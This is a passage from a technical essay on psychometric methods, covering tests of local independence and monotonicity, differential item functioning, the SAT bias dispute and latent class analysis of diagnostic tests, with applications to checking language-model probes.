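These classes only restate the data, and Suppes and Zanotti warn that such an artificial variable has little scientific interest. Their proof requires only that every complete pattern of answers has a probability, which is always true when the same people answer every question. This condition can fail in quantum physics, where some measurements can't be made together.

The construction still works if we require the latent variable to be a single number. We could number the classes 1 for neither journal, 2 for only A, 3 for only B and 4 for both. As this number rises, the chance of reading A goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and up to 1 again. Every other numbering also produces a dip for at least one journal, whereas the chance of reading each journal rises with education without a dip. Requiring the probability for every item to rise with the latent variable therefore excludes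 the empty explanation and keeps the sensible one.

### Why covariances can't be negative

Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, built a test on this requirement. It assumes that answers are locally independent given a single latent number, θ, and that the chance of a right answer to each question never falls as θ rises. The response curves can otherwise have any shape, including steps and plateaus. Psychometricians call these assumptions the monotone homogeneity model, and the Rasch and two-parameter models are special cases of it.

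Under this model, two questions can't have a negative covariance, even among people selected by their answers to the other questions. The argument has three steps:

1. Let P₁(θ) and P₂(θ) be the chances of answering the two questions correctly. The covariance of the answers is the average covariance at fixed θ plus the covariance of the two curves:

 Cov(X₁, X₂) = E[Cov(X₁, X₂ | θ)] + Cov(P₁(θ), P₂(θ)).

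 Local independence makes the first term zero.

2. Pick two people at random, with latent values θ and θ′. Both curves are at least as high for the person with the higher value, so (P₁(θ) − P₁(θ′))(P₂(θ) − P₂(θ′)) is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance of the curves, so that covariance can't be negative either.

3. Now consider only the people who got, say, exactly seven of the other questions right. This changes how many people there are at each value of θ. It doesn't change the chance of a right answer at a given θ, because under local independence the other answers carry no further information about these two questions. Steps 1 and 2 hold for any distribution of θ, so they hold in this group too.

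The same reasoning applies to any other way of grouping people by their remaining answers. Rosenbaum's full theorem also covers sets of questions. If two scores never fall when a wrong answer becomes right, as with the totals on two halves of a test, their covariance within each group must be non-negative. This property is called conditional association.

In the report version, *Testing the Local Independence Assumption in Item Response Theory IRT* (1984), Rosenbaum analyzed an Advanced Placement biology examination, which American high-school students can take for college credit. His statistical test rejected local independence for every possible set of non-decreasing curves. This is a stronger result than a high Q3 because the choice of curve can't explain it.

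A hypothetical biology examination shows how such a rejection can happen. Suppose 10,000 students take it. Half of them know genetics, half know ecology, and knowing one subject is independent of knowing the other, so 2,500 students know both, 2,500 know neither, 2,500 know only genetics, and 2,500 know only ecology. The examination has two questions on each subject. Students get a question right 80% of the time if they know its subject and 20% of the time if they don't.

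Over all the students, the first genetics question and the first ecology question are uncorrelated. But 5,000 students get exactly one of the *other* two questions right, and their answers look like this:

| | Ecology question right | Ecology question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics question right | 1,088 | 1,412 |
| Genetics question wrong | 1,412 | 1,088 |

If the answers were independent, 1,250 of these students would get both right. The correlation is negative (−0.13) because 3,400 of the 5,000 know exactly one of the two subjects, so a student who does well on genetics probably doesn't know ecology.

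Rosenbaum combined the groups into one test using a version of the Mantel–Haenszel statistic. The analyst counts the people in each group who got both questions right, subtracts the number expected under independence, and adds up the differences. Dividing the total by its standard deviation, after a small correction, gives a Z value. In the invented examination, the students who got neither or both of the other questions right show no covariance, so the total shortfall is 162 and Z is about −6.9. A Z below −1.64 rejects the model at the 5% level.

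### What a negative or positive covariance leaves open

A negative covariance shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. In the invented examination, the false assumption is that there is a single ability, since the answers are independent once we hold both kinds of knowledge fixed. Likewise, a negative covariance between two probes would show that one latent variable that raises every probe's output can't account for the whole set, but not that either probe is contaminated.

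A positive covariance is less informative, because the test allows even the unusually large positive covariance between two nearly identical questions. *Conditional independence in a clustered item test* gives a real example from the Australian Scholastic Aptitude Test, where questions come in clusters. Relationships between questions were usually positive, as a rising latent variable requires, but the questions were not conditionally independent, and the departures from independence were larger within clusters.

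Ellis and Sijtsma (2023) proved in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* that data generated by several latent variables can also pass many of the simpler checks. They considered tests in which each question depends on one of several independent traits. In such a test, every pair of questions has a non-negative covariance, even among students who gave the same answers to all the other questions. In the invented examination, the negative covariance appears only when the analyst groups students who got only the other genetics question right with those who got only the other ecology question right.

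So an analyst would ideally check every possible grouping, but there are far too many. For a test of J right-or-wrong questions, Ligtvoet (2022), in *Incomplete Tests of Conditional Association for the Assessment of Model Assumptions*, gives the number of conditions as

(2^d − 1) × J(J − 1)/2, where d = 2^(J−2).

Here d is the number of answer patterns on the other questions, and 2^d − 1 is the number of non-empty groups of those patterns. Four questions give 90 conditions, five give 2,550 and six give 983,025. Small groups are also a problem. When Ligtvoet analyzed four reasoning tasks taken by 425 pupils, 33 of the 78 conditions that could be checked had the wrong sign, but only one of those violations was statistically significant.

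In practice, analysts therefore group people by their total on the other questions. That works well if the test measures two traits with equal numbers of questions, but if it has only a few questions on one trait, the total mostly reflects the other. Ellis and Sijtsma instead use a weighted total. They fit regressions in one part of the sample to predict each of the two questions from the rest. They then add the two predictions and use the sum to divide the other part into ten groups.

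They compared the methods in simulations with 5,000 people and 12 questions. When six questions measured each trait, the test using the plain total detected the second trait 95% of the time, and the test using the weighted total 79%. When two questions measured one trait and ten measured the other, the rates fell to 23% and 36%. Each of these tests used a single pair of questions. *An Overall Test of Pairwise Mean Conditional Covariances in IRT* (Ellis, Van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2025) compares 20 ways of combining all the pairs into one test. Among those that controlled false alarms, the most powerful treated the Z values of different pairs as uncorrelated.

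Probe scores aren't right-or-wrong answers, but this is not a serious obstacle. Ellis and colleagues note that in 1986 Paul Holland and Rosenbaum extended the theorem to items with more than two values. For a single pair, the three-step argument also works if P₁ and P₂ are the average scores at each value of θ.

### Using the test to choose items

Straat, Van der Ark and Sijtsma (2016), in *Using Conditional Association to Identify Locally Independent Item Sets*, turned the theorem into a procedure for removing dependent items. Negative local dependence between two items can make their covariance negative. Positive dependence can't, so the procedure checks for its effect on other items.

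Among pupils who got the first of two questions about a glacier passage right, the weaker readers are more likely to know about glaciers, since otherwise they would probably have got it wrong. Reading ability and knowledge of glaciers are therefore negatively related in this group. If the second question depends mostly on knowing about glaciers, it can have a negative covariance with a question about a different passage among these pupils.

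The indirect effect is weaker. In calculations with five items, Straat and colleagues found that about 77% of the relevant covariances were negative when two items had negative local dependence, but only about 32% when the dependence was positive. When one item's curve dipped in the middle, almost none were negative, so the procedure can't detect that kind of violation.

The procedure estimates the probability that each relevant covariance is negative, adds up these probabilities for each item or pair, and flags totals that are much higher than the rest. It then removes the item with the most flags and repeats the process until no flags remain.

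To test it, they simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people and 16 items scored from 0 to 4. Eight items were locally independent, and the other eight formed four dependent pairs. The procedure correctly kept independent items 89.5% of the time. The paper's abstract puts its success with inconsistent items at "up to 90%", but the rate varied a lot with the type of dependence:

| Dependence within the pair | Removed at least one item | Removed exactly one item |
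|---|---|---|
| Weak positive | 41.9% | 26.2% |
| Strong positive | 89.9% | 24.0% |
| Weak negative | 97.6% | 66.3% |
| Strong negative | 99.9% | 33.8% |

Removing one item is enough to break up a dependent pair, so the last column gives the ideal outcome, but the procedure often removed both items. Weak positive dependence is the hardest to detect. This is a problem for probes because a small shared contamination would usually take this form.

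Straat and colleagues also applied the procedure to a personality questionnaire that 3,111 people had answered. It removed one of seven items about negative feelings and three of seven about social inhibition. The negative-feelings item it removed, "is often down in the dumps", agreed with the rest of its scale better than any other item did. That is understandable, since other items on the scale cover feeling unhappy and taking a gloomy view of things. The procedure can therefore remove an item that is a good measure of the trait.

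### Items that affect one another

All of these tests treat a common cause as the normal reason for items to correlate. In network psychometrics, the explanation is instead that the items affect one another directly. For example, insomnia may cause fatigue, and fatigue may make it hard to concentrate. The three symptoms would then be correlated even if no underlying depression caused them all.

A common network model for yes-or-no items is

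P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp(Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of items. The number bᵢ reflects how common item i is, and φᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between items i and j. If φᵢⱼ is zero, the two items are independent once all the other items are fixed.

Such a network can give exactly the same probabilities as a model with one latent variable. Suppose that each link is a product, φᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, with every aᵢ positive, and let t = Σ aᵢxᵢ. Because xᵢ is 0 or 1, xᵢ² = xᵢ, so the links add up to t²/2 minus a term for each separate item. Absorbing those terms into new constants cᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ²/2 gives

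P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp(Σ cᵢxᵢ) × exp(t²/2).

For a standard normal variable z, the average of exp(tz) is exp(t²/2). Substituting this average gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ average over z of [exp((c₁ + a₁z)x₁) × … × exp((cₙ + aₙz)xₙ)].

At each value of z, the probability now splits into a separate factor for each item, so the items are locally independent. Each item also has a rising two-parameter curve with discrimination aᵢ. The only complication is that the latent variable is no longer exactly normally distributed in the population. The two models predict the same frequency for every pattern of answers, so they cannot be distinguished by any amount of data on these items.

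Other networks are easier to distinguish from a single latent variable. If insomnia is linked only to fatigue, and fatigue only to concentration, the links don't have the product form. But an analyst could add more latent variables until the fit was perfect again.

*A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model* (Kang, Liu and Ying, 2017) combines the two explanations. In its model, latent classes explain most of the dependence between items, and a network with few links explains the rest. In simulations with dependent items, this model estimated the parameters much more accurately than the standard model, which has no network. It can find dependent pairs that nobody suspected in advance, but it separates the two explanations by assuming that direct links are rare.

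Interventions provide better evidence. If insomnia causes fatigue, a treatment that acts only on sleep should also reduce fatigue, but it shouldn't if depression causes both. With an ordinary test, an analyst could change the order of the questions, because answering one question can't affect the answers to earlier ones.

Two probe scores from the same activation can't affect each other, because each is only a calculation on that activation. But the network could use its representation of one concept to compute another at a later layer. Researchers could test this by steering along the first concept's direction, v, and measuring the second concept's probe score at that later layer. Measuring it at the same layer as the steering wouldn't work, because steering along v changes the second score, w₂·h + b, in proportion to w₂·v whether or not the network uses one concept to compute the other.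 Even the later-layer result would be ambiguous if steering along v also changed the representation of a common cause of both concepts.

Network psychometricians also have their own way to find redundant items, called unique variable analysis. It estimates a network and then calculates the weighted topological overlap of each pair, which is high when two items have a strong link and similar links to everything else. With positive links, the overlap is

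(φᵢⱼ + Σ φᵢₖφₖⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − φᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other items and kᵢ is the total strength of item i's links. Suppose that two items have a link of 0.5 and each has one other link of 0.3. If those other links go to the same item, the overlap is 0.59/1.3 = 0.45. If they go to different items, it is 0.5/1.3 = 0.38.

The method's developers used simulated continuous scores, five-point scales and yes-or-no answers to compare it with other ways of detecting local dependence. Versions based on this overlap did best overall, and fixed cut-offs worked better than significance tests. Because the method accepts continuous scores and needs no concept labels, it would be easy to try on probes. A high overlap would show that two probes are near-duplicates, but not why.

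### One rising variable for a set of probes

Rosenbaum's test doesn't need labels either, only scores from a large sample of inputs. With ten deception probes, a researcher could take each pair, group the inputs by the total of the other eight scores, and look for negative covariances between the two scores within each group. The test relies on a demanding assumption that no probe's average score falls as the same latent variable increases.

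That assumption is reasonable for ten probes that are all supposed to detect deception, and a probe for honesty can be included by reversing the sign of its score. But some useful probes would fail even if they worked well. If the latent variable runs from negative to positive sentiment, a probe for neutral text should score highest in the middle, and reversing its sign would only turn the peak into a dip. Probes for different concepts, such as good food and good service, have no obvious single variable to rise with, so a negative covariance between them would be unsurprising.

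## Item bias: when equal people get unequal scores

The checks so far compare items with one another, but an item can also depend on something outside the test, such as who is answering it. The usual example comes from depression questionnaires, where women are more likely to report crying than equally depressed men.

*Test of item-response bias in the CES-D scale* (Cole, 2000) analyzed the answers of 2,340 older adults in New Haven to the CES-D, a common 20-item depression questionnaire. Among people with the same overall level of symptoms, women's odds of giving a higher answer to "crying spells" were 2.14 times men's (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 2.82). At the same level of symptoms, Black respondents' odds of a higher answer were 2.29 times those of white respondents for "people are unfriendly" and 2.96 times for "people dislike me". *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression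 Scale* (Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2013) pooled 4,622 people from five samples and plotted the answers to each CES-D item against the total score. Crying was the only item for which men's and women's curves clearly differed.

Other questionnaires give similar results. *State of the psychometric methods* tested 51 depression items and found a gender difference in three, two about crying and one about disliking one's body. In *General and specific components of depression and anxiety in an adolescent population*, the two biased items were "I cried a lot" and "I thought I looked ugly". At the same level of depression, girls were 0.91 standard deviations more inclined than boys to report crying. But allowing for the bias in both items only reduced the estimated sex difference in depression from 0.52 to 0.49 standard deviations.

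### Group membership as one more item

Psychometricians call this kind of bias differential item functioning, or DIF. An item has no DIF if, at every value of the latent variable θ, the answers to it are independent of group membership G:

P(Xᵢ = x | θ, G) = P(Xᵢ = x | θ).

Women can still be more depressed than men on average. The condition only requires that a man and a woman who are equally depressed have the same chance of giving each answer.

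This is local independence with G in place of a second item. *Measuring stress in Australia* and *Assessment of depression in veterans across missions* both list the absence of DIF beside local independence among the properties of the Rasch model. We can even add G to the test as an extra item. Local independence for the enlarged test means

P(x₁, …, xₙ, g | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ) × P(g | θ).

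Summing over the answers to every item except the first gives P(x₁, g | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(g | θ), so the first item has no DIF. The same argument works for every other item. Conversely, if the items are locally independent within each group and none has DIF, the enlarged test is locally independent.

When the condition holds for a whole set of items, psychometricians call it measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers need to check for invariance before treating a language model's score on a human personality test as comparable to a person's.

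Correlations between items are a poor way to find DIF. Suppose half the people at some level of depression are women, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men endorse each of two items. If the answers are independent within each sex, their covariance in the mixed group is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01, and their correlation is 0.04. A Q3 cut-off of 0.2 would miss this DIF, even though women's odds of endorsing each item are 2.25 times men's. If only one item has DIF, it causes no residual correlation. An analyst therefore has to test the item directly against the group, just as a probe has to be tested directly against each nuisance.

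### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Nobody can observe θ, so analysts usually match people on their total score. Suppose that 600 men and 600 women fill in a questionnaire with a yes-or-no item about crying:

| Total score | Men, yes | Men, no | Women, yes | Women, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 270 | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 50 | 150 | 80 | 120 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 210 | 90 |

Overall, 52% of the women and 22% of the men say yes, so the women's odds are 3.9 times the men's. But the women in this example have higher total scores, which accounts for part of the gap. Within the three rows, the women's odds are 2.25, 2.0 and 2.33 times the men's.

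The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into one common odds ratio, α. For each row, the analyst multiplies the men who said yes by the women who said no and divides by the number of people in the row. The sum of these values goes on top. The bottom is the same calculation for women who said yes and men who said no:

α = (6 + 15 + 11.25) / (13.5 + 30 + 26.25) = 32.25 / 69.75 = 0.46.

The men's odds are therefore 0.46 times those of women with similar scores. Rosenbaum's test on the biology examination used the same kind of statistic, but compared people by their answer to a second question instead of by sex.

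The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, converts α to its "delta" scale. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the formula as

D = −2.35 ln(α),

which is 1.81 here. The sign shows the direction, and a positive value means that the focal group, in this case women, is more likely to endorse the item or get it right. ETS then sorts items into three categories:

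| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | D is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, intermediate | Anything between A and C |
| C, large | D is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 in size |

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, and a delta of 1.5 to an odds ratio of 1.89. In the example, D is 1.81 with a standard error of 0.34, so it is 2.4 standard errors above 1 and the item falls in category C. If every number in the table were a quarter as large, D would be the same, but its standard error would be 0.67. D would then no longer be significantly above 1, and the item would drop to category B.

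The crying item also reaches category C in real data. In *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale*, Han, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyzed 6,525 Koreans aged 60 or over and found a delta of 2.27 for "feel like crying", or an odds ratio of about 2.6. They still kept the item in their ten-item scale, which they built from the items that best separated more depressed people from less depressed ones.

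They defend the scale partly because it diagnoses depression about equally well in both sexes, with an AUROC of 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women. But this doesn't show that men's and women's scores are comparable. If every woman's score went up by two points, both AUROCs would stay the same because the ranking within each sex wouldn't change, but a shared cut-off would classify more women as depressed.

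### Logistic regression and SIBTEST

The Mantel–Haenszel method works best if the odds ratio is similar at every score. If women are more likely than men to endorse an item at low scores and less likely at high scores, the differences can cancel in the average. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The analyst fits

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG,

where P is the chance of a yes, S is the total score and G is 0 for men and 1 for women. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the item has no DIF. *Using Exact Tests from Algebraic Statistics in Sparse Multi-way Analyses* (2023) distinguishes uniform DIF, where the group shifts the log odds by the same amount at every level, from non-uniform DIF, where the shift varies. In the regression, uniform DIF means that β₃ is zero and β₂ isn't. As with Q3, analysts who have large samples also need a minimum effect size.

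SIBTEST, short for Simultaneous Item Bias Test, corrects an error that arises when people are matched on an imperfect score. Suppose a depression questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and men average 10 points and women 14. For people who score 16, the best estimate of the true score is 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 14.8 for a man but 14 + 0.8 × 2 = 15.6 for a woman, since an unusually high score is partly luck. Matching on the observed score compares women with slightly less depressed men, which can make a fair item look biased. SIBTEST divides the test into matching items, which the analyst assumes are fair, and one or more suspect items. It adjusts each group's average on the suspect items for the estimated difference in true scores, then averages the remaining gap over all the matching scores. The result depends on choosing fair matching items, which is hard to automate. *Analytic Selection of a Valid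 Subtest for DIF Analysis* tested ATFIND, a program for choosing them, and found it less than effective.

### When the total score is biased too

All three methods use the test itself to check its items for bias. This works if only a few items are biased, but it can give very misleading results if most are.

Suppose a questionnaire has ten equally severe yes-or-no items that follow the Rasch model. On eight of them, women's odds of saying yes are 2.7 times those of men with the same level of depression. The other two items are fair. An analyst unaware of this bias matches men and women on their total for all ten items. A woman with a total of five is typically less depressed than a man with the same total, because the biased items have raised her score. Among people with that total, the biased items have a delta of about 0.5, well within category A. The two fair items have a delta of about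 −2.1, so with enough people both would be classified in category C, as if they were biased in the opposite direction.

If all ten items shared the bias, every delta would be zero, and women would seem more depressed. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis. No matching score taken from the test can separate a bias that affects every item from a real difference between the groups.

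Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, show why more data don't help. In a simplified version of their argument, a woman's log odds of endorsing item i are

aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) + δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the item's bias. Add a constant c to every woman's θ and subtract aᵢc from every δᵢ. The log odds are exactly the same as before. "Women are more depressed, and the items are fair" and "women are equally depressed, and every item is biased" therefore predict the same answers.

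The standard solution is to use anchor items, which the analyst already knows to be fair. Setting δᵢ to zero for the anchors stops c from varying freely. But the analyst needs some reason to trust the anchors, and Wallin and Huang cite studies in which badly chosen anchors led to biased estimates and more false discoveries.

When nobody knows which items are fair, analysts often use purification. They test every item, remove the flagged ones from the total, match people again on what remains, and repeat. If only two of the ten items had the bias above, their deltas would start at about 2.1 and those of the eight fair items at about −0.5. Removing the two biased items from the total would bring the fair items' deltas to zero. With eight biased items, purification makes the mistake worse, because it removes the two fair items and the eight biased ones then show no bias relative to one another.

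Purification can also make DIF detection less accurate when the biases are evenly balanced between the groups, because they already cancel in the total. Zwick (2012) found this in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, but also found that purification improves detection when DIF mostly runs in one direction. Zwick still recommends purification if the likely pattern is unknown.

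Some newer methods estimate the biases and the group difference together, with a penalty on the total size of the biases. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes one attempt to do this without known anchors. Wallin and Huang's method also estimates which latent class each person belongs to, so it doesn't require known groups either. Among explanations that fit equally well, the penalty favours the one in which most items are fair. It is reasonable to assume this of a carefully edited test, but in the example with eight biased items, the penalty would again lead us to identify the two fair ones as biased. Wallin and Huang warn that their results should be interpreted with caution when DIF is widespread.

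Matching people on a variable from outside the test, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis, would avoid the circularity, as long as the diagnosis isn't biased in the same way.

### Screening in practice and the SAT dispute

Testing organizations have used these methods routinely for decades. *A Review of Recent Developments in Differential Item Functioning* (Mapuranga, Dorans and Middleton, 2008) reports that many of them still relied on essentially the same procedures as in the late 1980s. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010) describes how screening of SAT questions began in the same period. Test developers try out new questions on students before using them for scores. They prefer questions in category A, allow those in B and avoid those in C. Six SAT forms from 1999 had 468 different verbal questions, of which 452 were in category A, 15 in B and one in C when African American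 and white students were compared. African American students did better than matched white students on the one C question.

These figures show that screening removes most of the questions that would fail the same test again. They are weaker evidence that no biased questions remain, because Zwick found that the C rule often has a low detection rate, even in large samples. False alarms are also a problem. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* points out that if only about 5% of questions are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be due to chance.

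The best-known dispute about DIF concerns these SAT questions. Roy Freedle of ETS argued in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003) that the test was biased against Black students. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary, he argued that easy verbal questions tended to favour white students over Black students of equal proficiency, while some of the hardest questions favoured Black students. He thought this happened because easy questions use everyday words whose meanings depend more on the culture people grow up in, whereas people mostly learn difficult words through study. He proposed an additional score based on the harder half of the verbal questions.

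Freedle used a version of standardization, another matching method. It predicts how often the focal group would answer correctly if its members did as well as reference-group members with the same total score, then subtracts that prediction from the actual rate. In the crying example, if women answered yes at the same rate as men with the same score, 35% of them would say yes. The actual figure is 52%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

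Dorans, who also worked at ETS, objected that Freedle had left out students who skipped a question. Suppose two matched groups each have 40% of their students get a late question right, but half of one group never answer it. If the analyst counts only those who answered, that group's success rate doubles to 80%, and the question seems to favour them. Dorans found that correcting this greatly reduced the gains Freedle had reported from using the harder half. The harder half was also less reliable for African American students (0.83, against 0.89 for the easier half).

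Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated the analysis with later SAT forms and concluded that Freedle was right about the verbal section. Their main evidence was that a question's DIF correlated negatively with the share of students who answered it correctly, meaning African American students did relatively worse on easier questions. They found no such pattern in mathematics or for Latino students.

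Dorans replied that the correlation was unstable. The strongest and weakest values in Santelices and Wilson's study, −0.41 and −0.14, came from the same set of questions in two samples of Californian students, which included about 900 African American students in total. Dorans recalculated the correlation with nationwide data on 227,931 white and 28,753 African American students and emphasized a value of −0.18. But for that value Dorans measured difficulty by African American students' success rate, while Santelices and Wilson used the success rate of all students. With their measure, the nationwide correlation was −0.29, roughly midway between their two values. Using African American students' success rate raises the correlation, which here moves it closer to zero, because the same rate is part of the DIF calculation.

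So the pattern was real on the 1999 form, but weak, and it didn't generalize well. On the 1994 form, Dorans's nationwide correlation was −0.02. The effects on individual questions were also small. On the 1999 form, they ranged from 9 percentage points against African American students to 6 points in their favour, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

Neither side could have used this method to settle whether the whole test was biased. Matching students on total score almost automatically makes the average DIF close to zero, so the results don't show any bias that all the questions share. Dorans argues that the right way to judge colleges' use of the scores is by whether they predict grades equally well for different groups, and cites research in which the SAT predicted higher college grades for African American students than they earned. This check uses evidence from outside the test, though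 grades can be biased too.

### Explaining a flagged item

After an analyst flags an item, somebody has to decide whether the difference is unfair. This is fairly easy for crying items. Carleton and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural norms about showing emotion, and the content experts in *State of the psychometric methods* recommended setting those items aside. But *Measuring stress in Australia* warns that deleting items just to improve a model's fit can leave out important parts of what a questionnaire should measure.

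DIF in school test questions is usually harder to explain. Maeda and Lu describe reviews of flagged items as often confusing or inconclusive, and cite the psychometrician William Angoff's 1993 observation that the source of DIF is often difficult to identify. To look for patterns that reviewers might miss, they trained a language model to predict DIF from a question's wording, using a set of 42,180 questions from English and mathematics tests for US students in grades 3 to 11. They used about 80% of the questions for training and about 10% for the final test. R² is the share of the variation in DIF that the model predicted on those test questions.

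| Groups compared | Focal students per question | Standard deviation of DIF | Average standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Asian and white | 253 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Hispanic and white | 1,014 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Poorer and better-off | 1,404 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Black and white | 244 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| With and without disabilities | 324 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
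| English learners and others | 438 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Native American and white | 166 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Some of these values are low because the DIF estimates are noisy. For Native American students, the average standard error is larger than the spread of the estimates, so the model had almost nothing to predict. For girls and boys, noise accounts for at least (0.27 / 0.52)² = 27% of the variance, so even a perfect model could reach an R² of only about 0.73. Noise can't explain the result for English learners, whose DIF estimates varied the most and had a fairly small standard error. One possible reason for that result is that Maeda and Lu had to leave long reading passages out of the model's input for 37% of the questions.

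They then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Some influential words, such as "a" and "for", were hard to interpret. Names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour white students. But many of the words, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation", simply reflected the subject matter.

Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that, among students with the same total score, girls may do better on writing questions and boys on the others. Writing questions are a minority, so the total mostly reflects the other questions, and the writing questions get flagged. If most of the test were writing questions, the others would show DIF instead. If Maeda and Lu are right, a reviewer who searches a flagged writing question for unfair wording won't find any, because the question is a legitimate part of the test.

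The word scores are also only correlations. In Maeda and Lu's example, deleting the phrase "read the following story" might not reduce the DIF if one group is better at reading stories. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen students a reworded question and see whether the gap between the groups changes.

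## Medical tests without a gold standard

Matching people on a psychiatrist's diagnosis avoids the circularity in tests for item bias, but only if the diagnosis is right. Many diseases have no gold standard, which is a test accurate enough to treat as the truth. Researchers can still give several imperfect tests to the same people and estimate each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. This method, called latent class analysis, treats whether a person is ill as the latent variable. It normally assumes local independence, meaning that the tests' errors are unrelated among ill people and among healthy people.

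A test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy people who test negative. If a share π of the population is ill, the chance that two tests are both positive is

P(+, +) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂).

The other patterns of results have similar formulas. The analyst looks for the values of π, Se and Sp that best match how often each pattern occurs.

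### Whether the data are sufficient

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, counted the separate numbers in the data and the unknowns in the model. R tests have 2ᴿ possible patterns of results. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so they give 2ᴿ − 1 separate numbers. The model has 2R + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the prevalence.

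| Tests | Numbers in the data | Unknowns | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

Two tests are too few for an estimate, and three are just enough but leave nothing with which to check independence. Four tests leave six spare numbers, one for each pair of tests. Oberski and Vermunt (2018), in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment in Binary Data*, confirmed that four tests are enough to estimate a dependence for every pair, as long as each dependence is equally strong in ill and healthy people. Separate strengths for the two groups would add 12 unknowns, more than the six spare numbers can determine.

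Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they used two populations with different prevalences. Each population gives three numbers, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, namely four error rates and two prevalences. This extra assumption means that neither test has item bias between the populations.

Hui and Walter's example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate group of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is good evidence for the estimated sensitivities. This check required outside data, because the model fits six unknowns to six numbers and so can't be tested on those numbers. Hui and Walter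 considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

### How shared misses look like accuracy

Suppose tests A and B each miss 20% of ill people. If their misses are independent, both tests miss the same 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of ill people. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and that share rises to 4% + 8% = 12%.

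Two tests' misses can be correlated for ordinary medical reasons. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, discuss schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. A common test looks for the worms' eggs in stool and often misses light infections. Any other test that misses light infections will tend to miss the same people.

For example, suppose tests A and B each detect 80% of 1,000 ill people and never give a false alarm. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both tests detect 720 of the ill people, each test alone detects another 80, and 120 test negative on both, as healthy people do. An analyst who assumes independent errors expects A to detect the same share of all ill people as of those B detects, and so estimates A's sensitivity as 720/800 = 90%. Since A detects 800 people, the analyst estimates that 800/0.9 ≈ 889 people are ill. Of these, 880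 tested positive at least once, so the analyst concludes that both tests missed 9 people instead of 120.

A third test doesn't solve the problem. Under independence, the covariance between two tests' results over the whole population is

cov(T₁, T₂) = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂, where J = Se + Sp − 1.

J is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test, so closer agreement implies greater accuracy. Suppose that half the population is ill and that A, B and a third test, C, all have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Each pair then has a covariance of 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. If A's and B's misses correlate at 0.5, their covariance rises by 0.5 × 0.08 to 0.13, and a model that assumes independence explains the increase by changing its estimates:

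| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 41% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 80% | 93% |
| Specificity of A and B | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity of C | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity of C | 80% | 71% |

These estimates reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns exactly, so no measure of fit could reveal the mistake. The model in effect classifies many of the ill people whom A and B both miss as healthy. C's correct detections of these people then count as false alarms, so C looks like the worst test even though it is the only one with independent errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives general formulas for the three-test estimates and concludes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

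### How large the bias is

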